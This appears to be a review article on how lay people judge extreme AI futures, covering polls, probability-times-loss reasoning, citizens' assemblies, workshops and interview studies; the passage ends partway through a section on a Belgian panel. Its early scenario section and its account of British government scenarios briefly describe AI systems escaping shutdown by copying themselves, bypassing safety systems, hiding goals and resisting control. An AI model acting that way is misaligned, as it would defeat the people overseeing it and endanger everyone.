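# Public deliberation about extreme AI futures and how lay people judge the risks

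## What extreme AI futures are and how the public comes to judge them

Public deliberation about extreme AI futures is organised discussion in which people with no special knowledge of artificial intelligence consider the best and worst it might do to human life. Evidence is patchy on what ordinary people conclude about AI utopia and AI catastrophe once they have thought and talked about them. Much of the organised discussion so far has concerned nearer and milder futures, while most people who have given a view on human extinction did so in a poll, in a few seconds and without discussing it with anyone.

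An extreme AI future is a scenario in which AI transforms human life almost wholly for the better or for the worse. In a very good one, AI systems might do most scientific research and run most factories by the 2050s. Doctors can cure cancer and dementia, energy costs next to nothing, and every household has enough income that nobody needs a job. In a very bad one, companies and armies hand the same kind of work to AI systems whose goals differ from the ones their makers intended. The systems treat human interference as an obstacle, copy themselves to places where nobody can switch them off, and eventually release an engineered disease that kills everyone. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a dictatorship that AI surveillance makes impossible to overthrow.

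*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) contrasts two prominent advocates of these stories, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The institute expects AI that surpasses human intelligence to pursue goals at odds with human well-being, and wants governments to halt or strictly regulate its development. Andreessen presents faster technological progress as the only viable path. One person can believe much of both stories. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, many of those who gave high probabilities to bad outcomes also gave high probabilities to good ones, a pattern that a study measuring only fear will miss.

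### Probability times loss

A lay risk judgement is a non-specialist's view of how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and whether it is acceptable. Engineers and insurers usually combine the first two by multiplying them:

risk = probability × loss

Suppose a dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, and a failure would kill 2,000 people. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of 2 deaths a year. A chemical plant with a 1 in 10 chance each year of an accident that kills 20 people has the same expected loss, so a regulator who goes by expected loss alone would pay as much to remove one danger as the other. The regulator can estimate the probabilities from the records of many dams and many plants. After either accident, most people are still alive to rebuild and learn from it.

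Human extinction has no such record. With a world population of 8 billion, someone who gives extinction by AI a 10% chance gets an expected loss of 800 million deaths, and someone who gives it a one-in-a-million chance gets 8,000. The first figure would justify shutting down almost any industry, while the second is well below the number of people who die on American roads each year. Both calculations are correct, and the results differ only because the assumed probabilities do. Experts cannot supply the missing number because they disagree widely too. In that survey, one in ten researchers put at least a 25% chance on outcomes in the range of human extinction, and the rest gave lower probabilities.

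The loss is no easier to estimate. Eight billion deaths covers only the people now alive. If we also count those who would otherwise have been born, say 100 trillion of them, a one-in-a-billion probability of extinction gives an expected loss of 100,000 lives, which would seem to justify almost any precaution. But the calculation must also include the enormous losses from delaying cures and abundance. Using an average is itself a problem. A shipping insurer can afford to lose one vessel because the others return, but nobody would survive extinction to be compensated.

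A common way around this is to set a maximum acceptable probability and reject any risk that exceeds it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. The 272 experts estimated that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Several risks stayed at 10% or higher even with practical countermeasures, a level that most risk governance frameworks would consider unacceptable. A ceiling avoids the multiplication but still requires a probability estimate. Someone also has to judge whether 10% is too high and whether a million deaths belong in the same category as $100 billion in losses, which probability estimates can't settle.

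The formula also leaves open whose loss is meant, and people rate the risk to society differently from the risk to themselves. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 40.3% of Americans rated generative AI, which produces text and images, as very or extremely risky for society, but only 23% rated it that risky for themselves.

### Likely, desirable, and what to do about it

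Studies of public opinion often conflate three judgements that can diverge: whether a future is likely, whether it is desirable, and what anyone should do about it. A person may think a world without work is likely and dread it, because work gives their days structure or because they doubt that the owners of the machines will share the gains. Another may fear extinction and still oppose a national ban on advanced AI because they think other countries would keep developing it.

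The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports a gap between what people expect and what they want. Around half of the respondents expected developers to build advanced AI "quickly with minimal safeguards", while 73% favoured slow and heavily regulated development. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI and chose the answer options, so the exact size of the 73% is open to some doubt, but there is little reason to doubt that many people expect a course they do not want.

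Voters can also think an AI catastrophe is likely without treating it as a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June. Some 27% called it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters both thought extinction was possible and left AI off that list. This doesn't show that they don't care, as the title claims. Jain explains the result by saying that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives. Some respondents may also believe that no politician can do anything about it, or use "likely" loosely. Others may have chosen two more immediate concerns, such as paying rent.

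### How a mini-public works

Deliberation is organised discussion in which participants receive information, exchange reasons and then reach a judgement. A mini-public is a group chosen, usually by lottery, to resemble the population and deliberate on its behalf. More than 1,000 such processes have taken place worldwide, according to *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?*, a paper on deliberative technology by DemNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies.

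Organisers typically recruit participants in two stages. They first send invitations to a large random sample of households, and people willing to take part reply with their age, sex, education and place of residence. The organisers then draw a group from these volunteers that matches the population on those traits, which is called stratification. People who agree to spend weekends discussing AI may well differ from those who decline, so some organisers also stratify by attitude to the topic.

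Participants then read briefing papers and question specialists, campaigners and people affected by the issue. This stage is unusually difficult for extreme AI futures, because pairing a speaker who expects extinction with one who thinks the idea absurd looks balanced but suggests that informed opinion is evenly split. The framing of the task can also influence participants. Evaluators of the Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis, an international mini-public, found that its framing may have steered members towards cutting emissions and away from adapting to a warmer climate, possibly to the benefit of richer people.

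Participants talk mostly in small groups. A facilitator keeps time, brings in quieter members and stops anyone from dominating, without arguing for a position. How the process ends depends on the format.

| Format | Usual size and length | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | About 100 to 150 people, several weekends | Recommendations that members agree on or vote through |
| Citizens' jury | About 12 to 25 people, a few days | A verdict or short set of recommendations on a narrower question |
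| Deliberative poll | A few hundred people, often one weekend | Individual answers to the same questionnaire before and after discussion |
| Scenario workshop | A few dozen people, a day or two | Visions of the future, with obstacles and possible actions |

An assembly's recommendation can hide how strongly members disagreed on the way to it. A deliberative poll preserves the disagreement and shows who moved, but commits nobody to a common text. (DemNext counts a shared decision among the requirements of deliberation, alongside giving reasons and listening respectfully. A deliberative poll would fail that test, and most researchers count it anyway.)

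Scenario workshops are the loosest of the four. Organisers often invite officials and specialists along with residents and don't select participants by lottery, so the results are weak evidence of how common a view is. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026) describes a similar workshop. Government officials, AI experts, charity workers and people from industry split into five groups, and each group placed imagined AI agents on a timeline from 2025 to 2035 according to when developers could build and deploy them. This exercise yields judgements about how likely a fairly mild future is and how soon it might come, but not about whether anyone should want the agents.

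### American opinion in autumn 2026

To see what deliberation changes, we need to know what people think without it. The best recent figures come from people in the United States who answered questions without deliberating.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all. In another September poll, about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

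Quinnipiac's 73% reflects concern rather than an expectation of extinction. The poll asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Someone who puts the chance at 1% can honestly answer "very concerned" because the stakes are so high. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes the result to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk, and it supports little more than that.

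The same poll shows that concern about AI does little to determine which policy people prefer. Offered four options on the pace of development, 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a similar preference for slowing over stopping. Most Americans in the CBS poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose between two worries, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous agents. These findings are compatible because people who chose human misuse may also worry about autonomous agents.

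Opinion is lopsided on a much less extreme question, the speed of AI development. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre. About 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. Among Democrats, 76% said "too quickly", as did 54% of Republicans. Park (2026), in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, found that worry about the pace had risen in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October.

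This baseline is American, and the mood elsewhere is different. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled. The quality of the sample also matters a great deal when a poll measures unusual beliefs. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up for, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel.

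### Why a considered judgement can differ from a poll answer

Many people polled about AI have no settled view. Eileen Yam, a researcher at Pew, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI is not at the front of most people's minds. When Pew offers "not sure" as an answer, the percentage who choose it reaches the high teens or low twenties on some questions. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 16% chose it in February 2026 when asked how fast AI is advancing. Without that option, some of them would presumably have picked a side. Question wording can also change answers in other ways.

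A poll also lets people support a policy without working out what it involves. Voters in Jain's poll backed a universal basic income if AI caused widespread harm. Jerusalem Demsas, the editor of the magazine that ran the poll, pointed out that this might mean $15,000 a person or $50,000. Members of a citizens' assembly would have to ask how large the income should be and who would pay for it. They would also hear from people with different jobs and fears, and would have to give reasons that those people could accept. DemNext argues that an assembly's recommendation is more than an average of the views its members arrived with, because they use each other's objections to repair weak proposals.

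The considered judgement is not necessarily the better one. Participants may have learned something true about AI, or they may have followed a persuasive speaker or the most confident person in the group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk, notes that little work has examined whether people revise their beliefs about existential risk after hearing structured arguments. Even a clear shift is hard to interpret without a control group of comparable people who answer the same questions without the information or discussion, because a week of alarming news could change both groups' views in the same way.

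## Interviews and workshops on the best and worst AI futures

No published study appears to have recorded what one group of lay people concluded after considering both an extremely good and an extremely bad AI future. The evidence on how lay people weigh the two is therefore indirect. In some studies, the same people discussed both a good and a bad future, but both were mild. In others, people described extreme futures in individual interviews, or separate groups each worked on a single future and never compared them.

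*Breaching the Future* (2019) comes closest in design, though its subject is automated homes. In two focus groups of about 75 minutes each, participants watched a slideshow of an ideal smart home and then of one whose infrastructure had broken down. They could interrupt at any time. Afterwards, the researchers planned to ask whether they would live in such a home and, if not, "what would make it work for you?" Researchers could just as well use that last question to learn what conditions people would set for accepting advanced AI after a day of hearing about abundance and extinction. However, the comparison is limited because people could not leave an extreme AI future the way a family can move out of a broken smart home. Both groups also saw the ideal home first, and the order may have affected their reactions.

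### Five British futures, none of them good

*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), a report from the British Government Office for Science, contains the fullest lay discussion of dangerous advanced AI alongside milder alternatives. The research company Thinks recruited 32 people in three places, with varied backgrounds and opinions of AI. Each attended two workshops, one in person and one online.

Participants began by ranking four factors: the safety of AI, its capability, how widely people use it, and the constraints on it, such as laws. They then discussed the opportunities, risks and plausibility of five futures for 2030, and revisited their ranking. In the second workshop, they reviewed the researchers' account of what they had said and worked out who should do what in response.

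| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | What participants made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Developers release powerful open-source models, and accidents and misuse do serious harm | Largely plausible; fear of misuse outweighed hopes for medicine |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Firms automate jobs and profit, and the public turns against them | Inevitable; owners gain while older workers struggle to retrain |
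| AI "Wild West" | Many actors run moderately capable systems, and tools for crime multiply | Somewhat plausible if government regulates badly; a sense of powerlessness |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Very general systems spread quickly, and one may be able to bypass its safety systems | Mixed views on plausibility; open fear of the unknown and of losing human agency |
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slower than many expected and investors look elsewhere | The favourite; divided views on plausibility |

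Participants preferred AI Disappoints because it didn't frighten them and avoided the main dangers of the other four. Some were willing to see money wasted on AI to avoid those dangers. Others wanted to use the extra time to move slowly towards better systems.

GO-Science deliberately left out favourable futures because it wanted officials to test policies against difficult ones, and the facilitators kept reminding participants of this. Participants preferred a dull future in which AI failed to four troubled ones, but this doesn't show that the public would want AI to fail if better futures were possible. It is unclear, for example, whether they would have given up a cure for dementia to get the dull future. One participant thought AI that could cure a disease in half the time would be "worth it". Another made a rough comparison of expected losses and gains, fearing that terrorists with AI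 might kill more people than AI medicine would save.

The participants agreed that safety mattered most. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because the handout described a safer system as reliable, well understood and appropriately used, which few people would oppose. It also described a more capable system as one that needs less human oversight, so nobody could ask for better performance without also asking for more autonomy. Participants' views on how to reach a better future are more informative. They wanted safety measures to come before new capabilities. They wanted government to police profit-driven companies, and to tax and reinvest so that people who lost their jobs to AI could retrain. Some of the measures they supported went well beyond current policy, such as stopping companies from making staff redundant.

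The Knife Edge scenario came closest of the five to an extreme bad future, and its wording varies within the report. In GO-Science's executive summary, one system may be so general that nobody can evaluate it in all its uses. In the summary printed with the participants' reactions, the system may be able to bypass its safety systems. One participant worried that AI could "bypass security" and called that "not a risk worth taking", so the groups probably worked with the more alarming version.

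In June 2026 GO-Science replaced all five futures with a new set in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes the most extreme one, in which AI outperforms human experts at virtually all mental tasks from 2029 and packs decades of scientific breakthroughs into years, but hides goals that lead it to resist control. This scenario contains much of both extremes and would suit a lay discussion well, but this time GO-Science included no chapter on public engagement. Officials are also no longer asked to plan for AI Disappoints, the future that the 32 participants liked best. Even in the mildest new scenario, AI supports many scientific advances and automates many digital workflows as capably as people do.

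### Imagining a future and expecting it

The British participants found risks easier to picture than opportunities. GO-Science partly blamed its own gloomy scenarios, though people had voiced more concern than excitement before seeing any of them. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) instead asked people to invent their own scenarios.

The researchers interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. None studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and none worked in IT. Each interview lasted between 30 minutes and an hour. The students didn't hear one another's reasons, so this was not deliberation, but each had to describe a good future and a bad one, and could make them as extreme as they liked.

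The study depends on a distinction between imagining a future and expecting it. People can describe a future in detail without thinking it will probably happen, and can expect one without picturing much of it. Vicsek and Pinter therefore asked students to imagine a very negative and a very positive long-term future without worrying about likelihood, and asked separately what they thought would happen.

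The students found it easy to imagine bad futures. One described everything in flames, a civil war between humans and robots, a machine dictatorship and people living on in smaller civilisations. Many named *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*, and about a third of the sample used a title in place of a description, such as one student's "Like the Matrix!" Besides uprisings and dictatorships, the students talked about people becoming useless or growing apart.

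When describing good futures, students hoped that AI would cure diseases and take over dangerous jobs, but many had little to add. One said that healthcare and education would be much better and every country would be safer. Although the interviews covered the next 50 to 100 years, much of what students described was household help, such as robots that wash the dishes, cook and clean, or a home that obeys spoken commands. An easier life was by far the most common theme. A few students described a good future in detail, drawing on games, news about AI or the happy opening scenes of films that later turn dark.

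More than half of the students said the negative future was easier to talk about, while a smaller group said the positive one was. Some in the smaller group said they try to stay optimistic, and Vicsek and Pinter suspect some wishful thinking.

Vicsek and Pinter call the asymmetry an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of stories. Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. One student said that *Terminator* had influenced him even though he had never seen it. The students had almost no similar plots to draw on when imagining good futures.

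The gap looks real, at least among these students, but the explanation is less certain. "Like the Matrix!" conveys a vivid scene only because the interviewer knows the film, so the student may have imagined no more than the one who wanted better healthcare. The study also had no comparison group that grew up on optimistic science fiction. Bad futures may be easier to describe in any culture, because a catastrophe is a single event, while a good life for billions of people consists of many small things that differ from person to person. One student made a similar point, that a world where everyone is happy offers less drama. If that is the main reason, more cheerful films would help less than Vicsek and Pinter hope.

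An older British survey suggests that what looks like a failure to imagine good AI futures may partly be dislike of the ones on offer. In *"Scary Robots"*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) asked a nationally representative sample about four hopes and four fears for AI. The hopes were immortality (longer lives), ease (freedom from work), gratification (the satisfaction of desires) and dominance (power over others). The fears were inhumanity, obsolescence, alienation and uprising. Respondents didn't have to imagine the hopes, because the questionnaire supplied them, yet only ease and immortality produced more excitement than concern. The survey also dates from a time when 42% of respondents could give a plausible definition of AI and 25% thought it meant robots.

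The Budapest students first pictured AI futures from films, but on reflection they expected something much milder. One said that *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner* had come to mind at once, but that she didn't think things would go that way. Only six students called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two called it highly realistic. The most common view was that the stories contain some truth, "terribly amplified". Plots about machine takeovers left several students with a more ordinary concern about control and dependence. They typically placed the extreme version 100 to 200 years away, but thought that robots that make daily life easier were achievable.

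A researcher who collected only the participants' visions of burning cities would have wrongly reported that their generation expects the apocalypse. Vicsek and Pinter warn of the opposite mistake, in which people may dismiss a real danger because it resembles a film. A danger that seems 100 to 200 years away is also easy to ignore. By contrast, in the British government's most extreme scenario, AI systems conceal their goals from 2029.

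In the first round of interviews, many students had used nothing more advanced than Siri, and they drew mostly on films. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT or similar tools, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. The earlier students often assumed that AI would not make real art in the foreseeable future, but that assumption had largely disappeared by 2024–25. Different students took part in each round, so the comparison can't show that anyone changed their mind. Experience with AI did not produce bolder hopes, and students who based a good future on the AI they already used tended to describe a world much like the present one.

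### A utopia in Berlin

If people describe good futures badly because they have had little practice, an hour of practice should help. *No miracles, no aliens! How will AI transform liberal societies by 2036?* (SCRIPTS, 2026) describes a workshop that offers some support for this. SCRIPTS, a research cluster in Berlin, ran the workshop with a science-fiction bookshop in May 2026.

The 17 participants were not a cross-section of the city. They included a doctoral researcher, the head of AI at a Bavarian company, a retired IT specialist, someone who studies the neo-colonial behaviour of technology giants and someone who researches economies beyond growth. Two had written science fiction. They split into three groups, each coached by an expert on science fiction. Each group built one scenario for 2036, either a dystopia, a utopia or something ambivalent, which had to be plausible and concrete.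 Because each group built only one scenario, participants did not have to weigh a good future against a bad one.

Even the dystopia was mild for this subject. It began in a robot doctor's waiting room and ended with an Olympic opening ceremony that Berliners watched on giant screens, because the city had again failed to win the Games. The audience laughed. In the ambivalent future, children at one school learned with a state-run public-interest AI, while richer parents elsewhere paid for better models.

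According to SCRIPTS, the utopian group had the hardest job. Hermann (2026), a political scientist who coached the group, describes its work in *On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias*. Hermann had seen earlier workshops produce either clichés, such as flying cars, or unrealistic ideas about human nature. The members first listed uses of AI they would like to see, such as fairer healthcare, digital assistants for dealing with public offices, and teaching that leaves teachers more time for discussion. Then they drew a day in the life of a teenager, Kai. AI stays mostly in the background of Kai's life and helps with learning, friendships and civic projects. In SCRIPTS's account, it has also cut so much bureaucracy that a skate park is built in record time.

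Before they could sketch any of this, the members had to fix the politics of their imagined society. They broke up monopolies, socialised the profits of technology companies and introduced a basic income. These are preconditions, things that must be true of society before the future can happen, and none of them concerns what AI can do. The group more or less took the technology for granted and argued about who would own it and who would get the money. The British participants had a similar worry when they asked for taxes and retraining. A different group might have chosen different preconditions; technology investors, for example, might have started by abolishing regulations. One participant in Berlin remarked that each person's worldview strongly shaped the causes and effects they saw.

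Hermann reports that the whole group was enthusiastic about Kai's world. One member had never thought so positively about the future before, and came away with the idea that people can bring about whatever they can imagine. That idea conflates imagining a future with judging how likely it is, which Vicsek and Pinter carefully separated. The group showed that people can fill out a good future in an hour of scenario building, which is encouraging for anyone planning a longer deliberation, but the exercise didn't show that this future was any more likely than before.

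### The Global AI Dialogues

Vicsek and Pinter recommend backcasting as a remedy for the imagination gap. A group starts from a future it wants and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI* (Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags, 2025) describes the largest exercise of this kind with lay people, the Global AI Dialogues. Between July and December 2024, 284 people took part in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia. Some discussed generative AI and others discussed facial processing technologies such as facial recognition. The futures were desirable but not extreme. Participants talked about AI tutors, chatbots in public offices and cameras in the street, but not about an end to work or disease, or human extinction.

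*Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for dialogues about generative AI in Nigeria, Japan and Germany. Participants read introductory material at home, heard short talks and tried out a chatbot and an image generator. Each group, usually four to seven people with a trained facilitator, then went through five steps.

1. The group chose education, public services or the arts, after reading local news stories that included failed projects. Each topic came with a question, such as what would happen if personal AI learning companions became the standard in education.
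2. Members wrote the direct consequences on sticky notes, then the consequences of those consequences, in up to four rings. When ideas ran out, the facilitator handed round cards about known risks.
3. They voted for the consequences most worth discussing and rated each for likelihood and severity, with a written reason. Benefits went on a separate chart.
4. They agreed on an aim, which didn't have to involve AI, and mapped who would benefit, who should act, who might stand in the way and who might lose out.
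5. They described a future in which society had achieved the aim and worked backwards to the measures it would need.

In the third step, a group can rate a consequence as "possible" and "significant" and then argue about what to do, without multiplying probability by loss. This works well enough for biased chatbots, but a three-point scale from "unlikely" to "highly possible" is too coarse for the risk of extinction.

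All 14 groups included generative AI in the future they wanted. Ten chose to discuss education. Their main shared aim was to give everyone access to something valuable, such as knowledge, advice or public services.

| Country | Who took part | The future they wanted | Requirements that stood out | Most trusted to make AI safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 30 people in 5 groups, all on education | Students and teachers get better results in spite of the school system's limits | Affordable tools and connections; wider awareness and use of generative AI | AI companies (72%) |
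| Japan | 23 people in 4 groups, 3 on education and 1 on public services | Teaching and services that suit the individual and lighten the load on staff | Digital skills, so that nobody is left behind; accountability | An international institute run by experts (70%) |
| Germany | 23 people in 5 groups, 2 on education, 2 on public services and 1 on the arts | Personalised learning, simpler public services, and art that more people can make and enjoy | Accurate and unbiased systems; privacy | An international institute run by experts (74%) |

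Distrust of government may help explain the Nigerian preference for companies, since about 93% of the Nigerian respondents trusted their own government institutions very little or not at all. Participants in all three countries still held governments responsible for making sure AI was introduced well, and only one person, a German, thought AI needed no regulation. The Germans pressed hardest for binding law. The Japanese groups preferred standard guidelines and didn't want rules to stifle innovation.

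Six of the 14 groups, four of them German, named safety and robustness as a requirement, while 11 named access. In the British workshops, everyone ranked safety first. The difference is probably due largely to the futures they discussed, since a school chatbot is less frightening than a system that escapes its safeguards. But the British organisers had also included "safety" in the list they gave people to rank, while the 14 groups wrote their own lists.

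Ullstein and colleagues found somewhat less enthusiasm for facial processing than for generative AI. Depending on the country, 75% to 100% of participants said facial processing could be part of a desirable future, compared with at least 96% for generative AI. Hopes for public safety and convenience still dominated. Indians and Germans were more critical than Bolivians, Nigerians and Japanese. The risks that groups identified included the loss of anonymity and changes in how people behave when cameras can identify them. Bolivians and Nigerians looked to AI companies to make AI safe, while Mexicans who discussed generative AI gave weight to civil society organisations. In every country except Bolivia and Mexico, the government ranked second or third among the institutions people trusted. Nearly all participants wanted legally binding rules, 96% for facial processing and 93% for generative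 AI.

Hohendanner and colleagues left room for a future without generative AI, but no group chose one. This unanimity deserves some caution, because by then each group had spent much of the day on a question that began with the technology already in use. Participants had also signed up for a day about AI, which people who want no AI in schools had little reason to do. In all three countries, participants' attitudes at the start averaged around 4 on a five-point scale, and Hohendanner and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was rather educated.

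### What small and guided groups can show

Small studies are better at finding reasons than at counting the people who hold them. Suppose one person in 20 holds a particular idea of a good AI future. A researcher who interviews 60 random people has about a 95% chance of meeting at least one person who holds it (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). For a workshop group of five, the chance is about 23%. So there were enough Budapest interviews to turn up most ideas that were at all common among similar students, provided the students voiced them, but the interviews don't show what pensioners or engineers think. The utopian group in Berlin could easily have missed ideas that thousands of its neighbours hold, including quite different views of what has to change in politics first.

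Percentages from samples this small mean very little. The 74% of Germans and 70% of Japanese who trusted an international institute were 17 and 16 people out of 23. Even if the Germans had been a random sample, the true figure could plausibly lie between 56% and 92%. People in a group also influence one another, so the five German groups provide less independent evidence than 23 separate interviews would. Broad contrasts, such as the Nigerian groups' concern with cost and connections, are more reliable because they fit what is known about access to technology in each country.

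Self-selection is a bigger problem for extreme futures than for most topics. People who find talk of AI utopia ridiculous, or talk of extinction unbearable, are likely to decline to take part, yet their reactions are among those such a study most needs. The Dialogues balanced each group by age, gender and knowledge of AI, which doesn't help recruit these people. Thinks handled this better by recruiting people with different opinions of AI.

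The effect of guidance is harder to judge. A coach, a set of risk cards or a worksheet changes what people say, and similar conclusions in Nigeria, Japan and Germany may partly reflect the use of the same cards at every table. But most people have never had a reason to think about a world without work, and an unaided answer may reflect little more than a film they saw recently. Guided groups show what people can come up with when they get help, which is closer to what a citizens' assembly would need to know. To measure how much the help affects the answers, researchers would have to run some groups without the cards, or with cards about benefits instead of risks. None of these studies had such a control group.

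They also never asked anyone whether they would risk the worst future for a chance at the best. The Berlin participants didn't have to decide how much risk of catastrophe they would accept for Kai's world, and the British groups had no very good future to weigh against the Knife Edge.

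## Citizens' assemblies, juries and panels on AI

In five recent exercises in Switzerland, Belgium, Germany and Britain, groups of ordinary people spent several days deliberating about AI. No organiser asked them for a judgement on human extinction or on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything, and the organisers' accounts include no recommendation on either. Members did talk about control, by which they usually meant a person approving what a machine proposes. Most of the futures they discussed were a few years away and no more extreme than the loss of many jobs.

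| Exercise | Members and time | What the organisers asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 people, 4 days | Priority issues, with proposals for society and for politicians | 20 proposals on five issues |
| Belgium, 2024 | 60 people, 3 weekends | A view of how AI should develop in Europe, including priorities for the next five years | Nine key messages |
| University of Tübingen, 2024 | About 40 people, 4 Saturdays | Ideas on how science and society can shape AI research together | Nine recommendations |
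| UK People's Panel on AI, 2023 | 11 people, 4 days | A response to the AI Safety Summit and the public events around it | Seven recommendations |
| Brussels jury | 20 people selected, 9 at the last session, 3 days | Principles for an AI system that shares out electricity in a shortage | Seven principles |

### Four days in French-speaking Switzerland

The Swiss assembly is the most useful of the five for this subject, because its organisers had already asked several hundred people in the same region how much they worried about uncontrollable AI. The EPFL AI Center, part of the technical university in Lausanne, describes the process in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). It sent a questionnaire to 7,000 random addresses supplied by the Federal Statistical Office. Of the 734 people who filled it in, 177 offered to attend all four days, and the organisers drew 40 of them.

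The organisers stratified the draw by age, sex, education and political position. Graduates made up 44% of those who answered the questionnaire and 49% of the volunteers, but only 37.5% of the assembly. However, nine in ten recipients did not answer the letter, and the centre suspects that the technical topic put off some who felt they knew too little about AI.

Demoscan, a Swiss association that runs this kind of process, designed the four-day programme, which took place over two weekends in November 2025. On the first day, members agreed on rules for the discussion and heard Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center explain how AI developed, how it works and what resources it needs. They also talked with two members of parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens, about digital sovereignty, data security and regulation. On the second day, they questioned Salathé and Olga Baranova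 of the organisation CH++, then worked in small groups to write down the issues they cared about. After a preference vote, they had eight clusters of issues.

On the third day, the groups argued over which five clusters mattered most, merged some and dropped one as a separate theme. Each group then took one of the five issues and wrote one or two objectives for it. On the last day, the groups drafted proposals, and the whole assembly debated them and voted where it had to choose. Members watched the wording change on a large screen.

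The proposal to tax AI job losses went through all of these stages. In the survey, 59% of respondents were very or extremely concerned about losing jobs to automation, and half doubted that AI would create more jobs than it eliminated. The assembly made work one of its five issues. The group working on it aimed to guarantee dignity, and human and financial support, for people who lose their job to AI or whose role changes because of it. To fund this support, the assembly proposed to "tax or levy providers that generate lasting job losses because of AI". The proposal doesn't set a rate or explain how an official would tell a job lost to AI from one lost to a recession. The centre's report includes neither the earlier drafts nor the vote counts, so it is unclear whether members had noticed these difficulties.

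Fear of uncontrollable AI started out slightly stronger than fear for jobs, but it led to no proposal. In the survey, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. When respondents picked up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy, preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21.3% of all answers, while preventing unemployment and supporting workers received 9.1%. The assembly reversed that order. Unfamiliarity with the idea can't explain the reversal, since all 40 members had filled in the same questionnaire.

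The most likely explanation is that jobs fit the task better. Switzerland already has unemployment insurance, trade unions and retraining funds, and a group with one day for drafting can propose changes to them. It has no similar set of institutions for dealing with uncontrollable AI. Members may also have been less worried after four days. In an exit survey of 39 of them, views of AI had become more favourable on average, and the shift was statistically significant.

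Members did return to the question of control at the end. The preamble to their proposals, which grew out of spontaneous closing remarks, contains the slogan "AI, good servant, bad master". Members didn't want AI to make decisions in their place and called for limits on how far AI systems can decide autonomously. They also wanted everyone to stay free not to use AI. The EPFL AI Center's shorter summary, *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, lists "meaningful human control" as one of the proposals' three central themes. This is a generous reading, because no proposal specifies who should limit the autonomy of AI systems or how. Members asked for a federal AI office and an independent audit body, and both could take on the job, but members didn't give it to either.

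### Open agendas in Belgium and Britain

The Belgian panel had much more freedom to bring up an extreme future. *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, from the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, reports that the organisers asked the panel how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought, and what European governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. The organisers sent 16,200 invitations, received 1,170 positive replies and drew 60 people, deliberately including a larger share of young people than in the population. Only three dropped out.

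The organisers worried that an opening lecture on AI and its challenges would set the panel's agenda. So they started with demonstrations of 15 current AI applications, in fields such as health, defence and the media, and asked members what these made them think and feel. Members then chose the themes, and experts responded to what the members had raised. The organisers left out technical explanations of how AI works because they considered the members' expertise to be social and human.

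One member, Jonny, came close to the subject of existential risk in a poem that the panel chose as its introduction. He compared AI to TNT and the splitting of the atom, and wrote that "the genie is out of the bottle, a world without AI is gone". In its key message on global agreements, the panel cited nuclear weapons, landmines and the climate as problems on which countries have managed to agree, and asked the EU to lead on an agreement for AI. But the members wanted agreements about the climate impact of AI, social justice and ethics, which included rules for AI in armed conflict but not limits on how capable AI may become.

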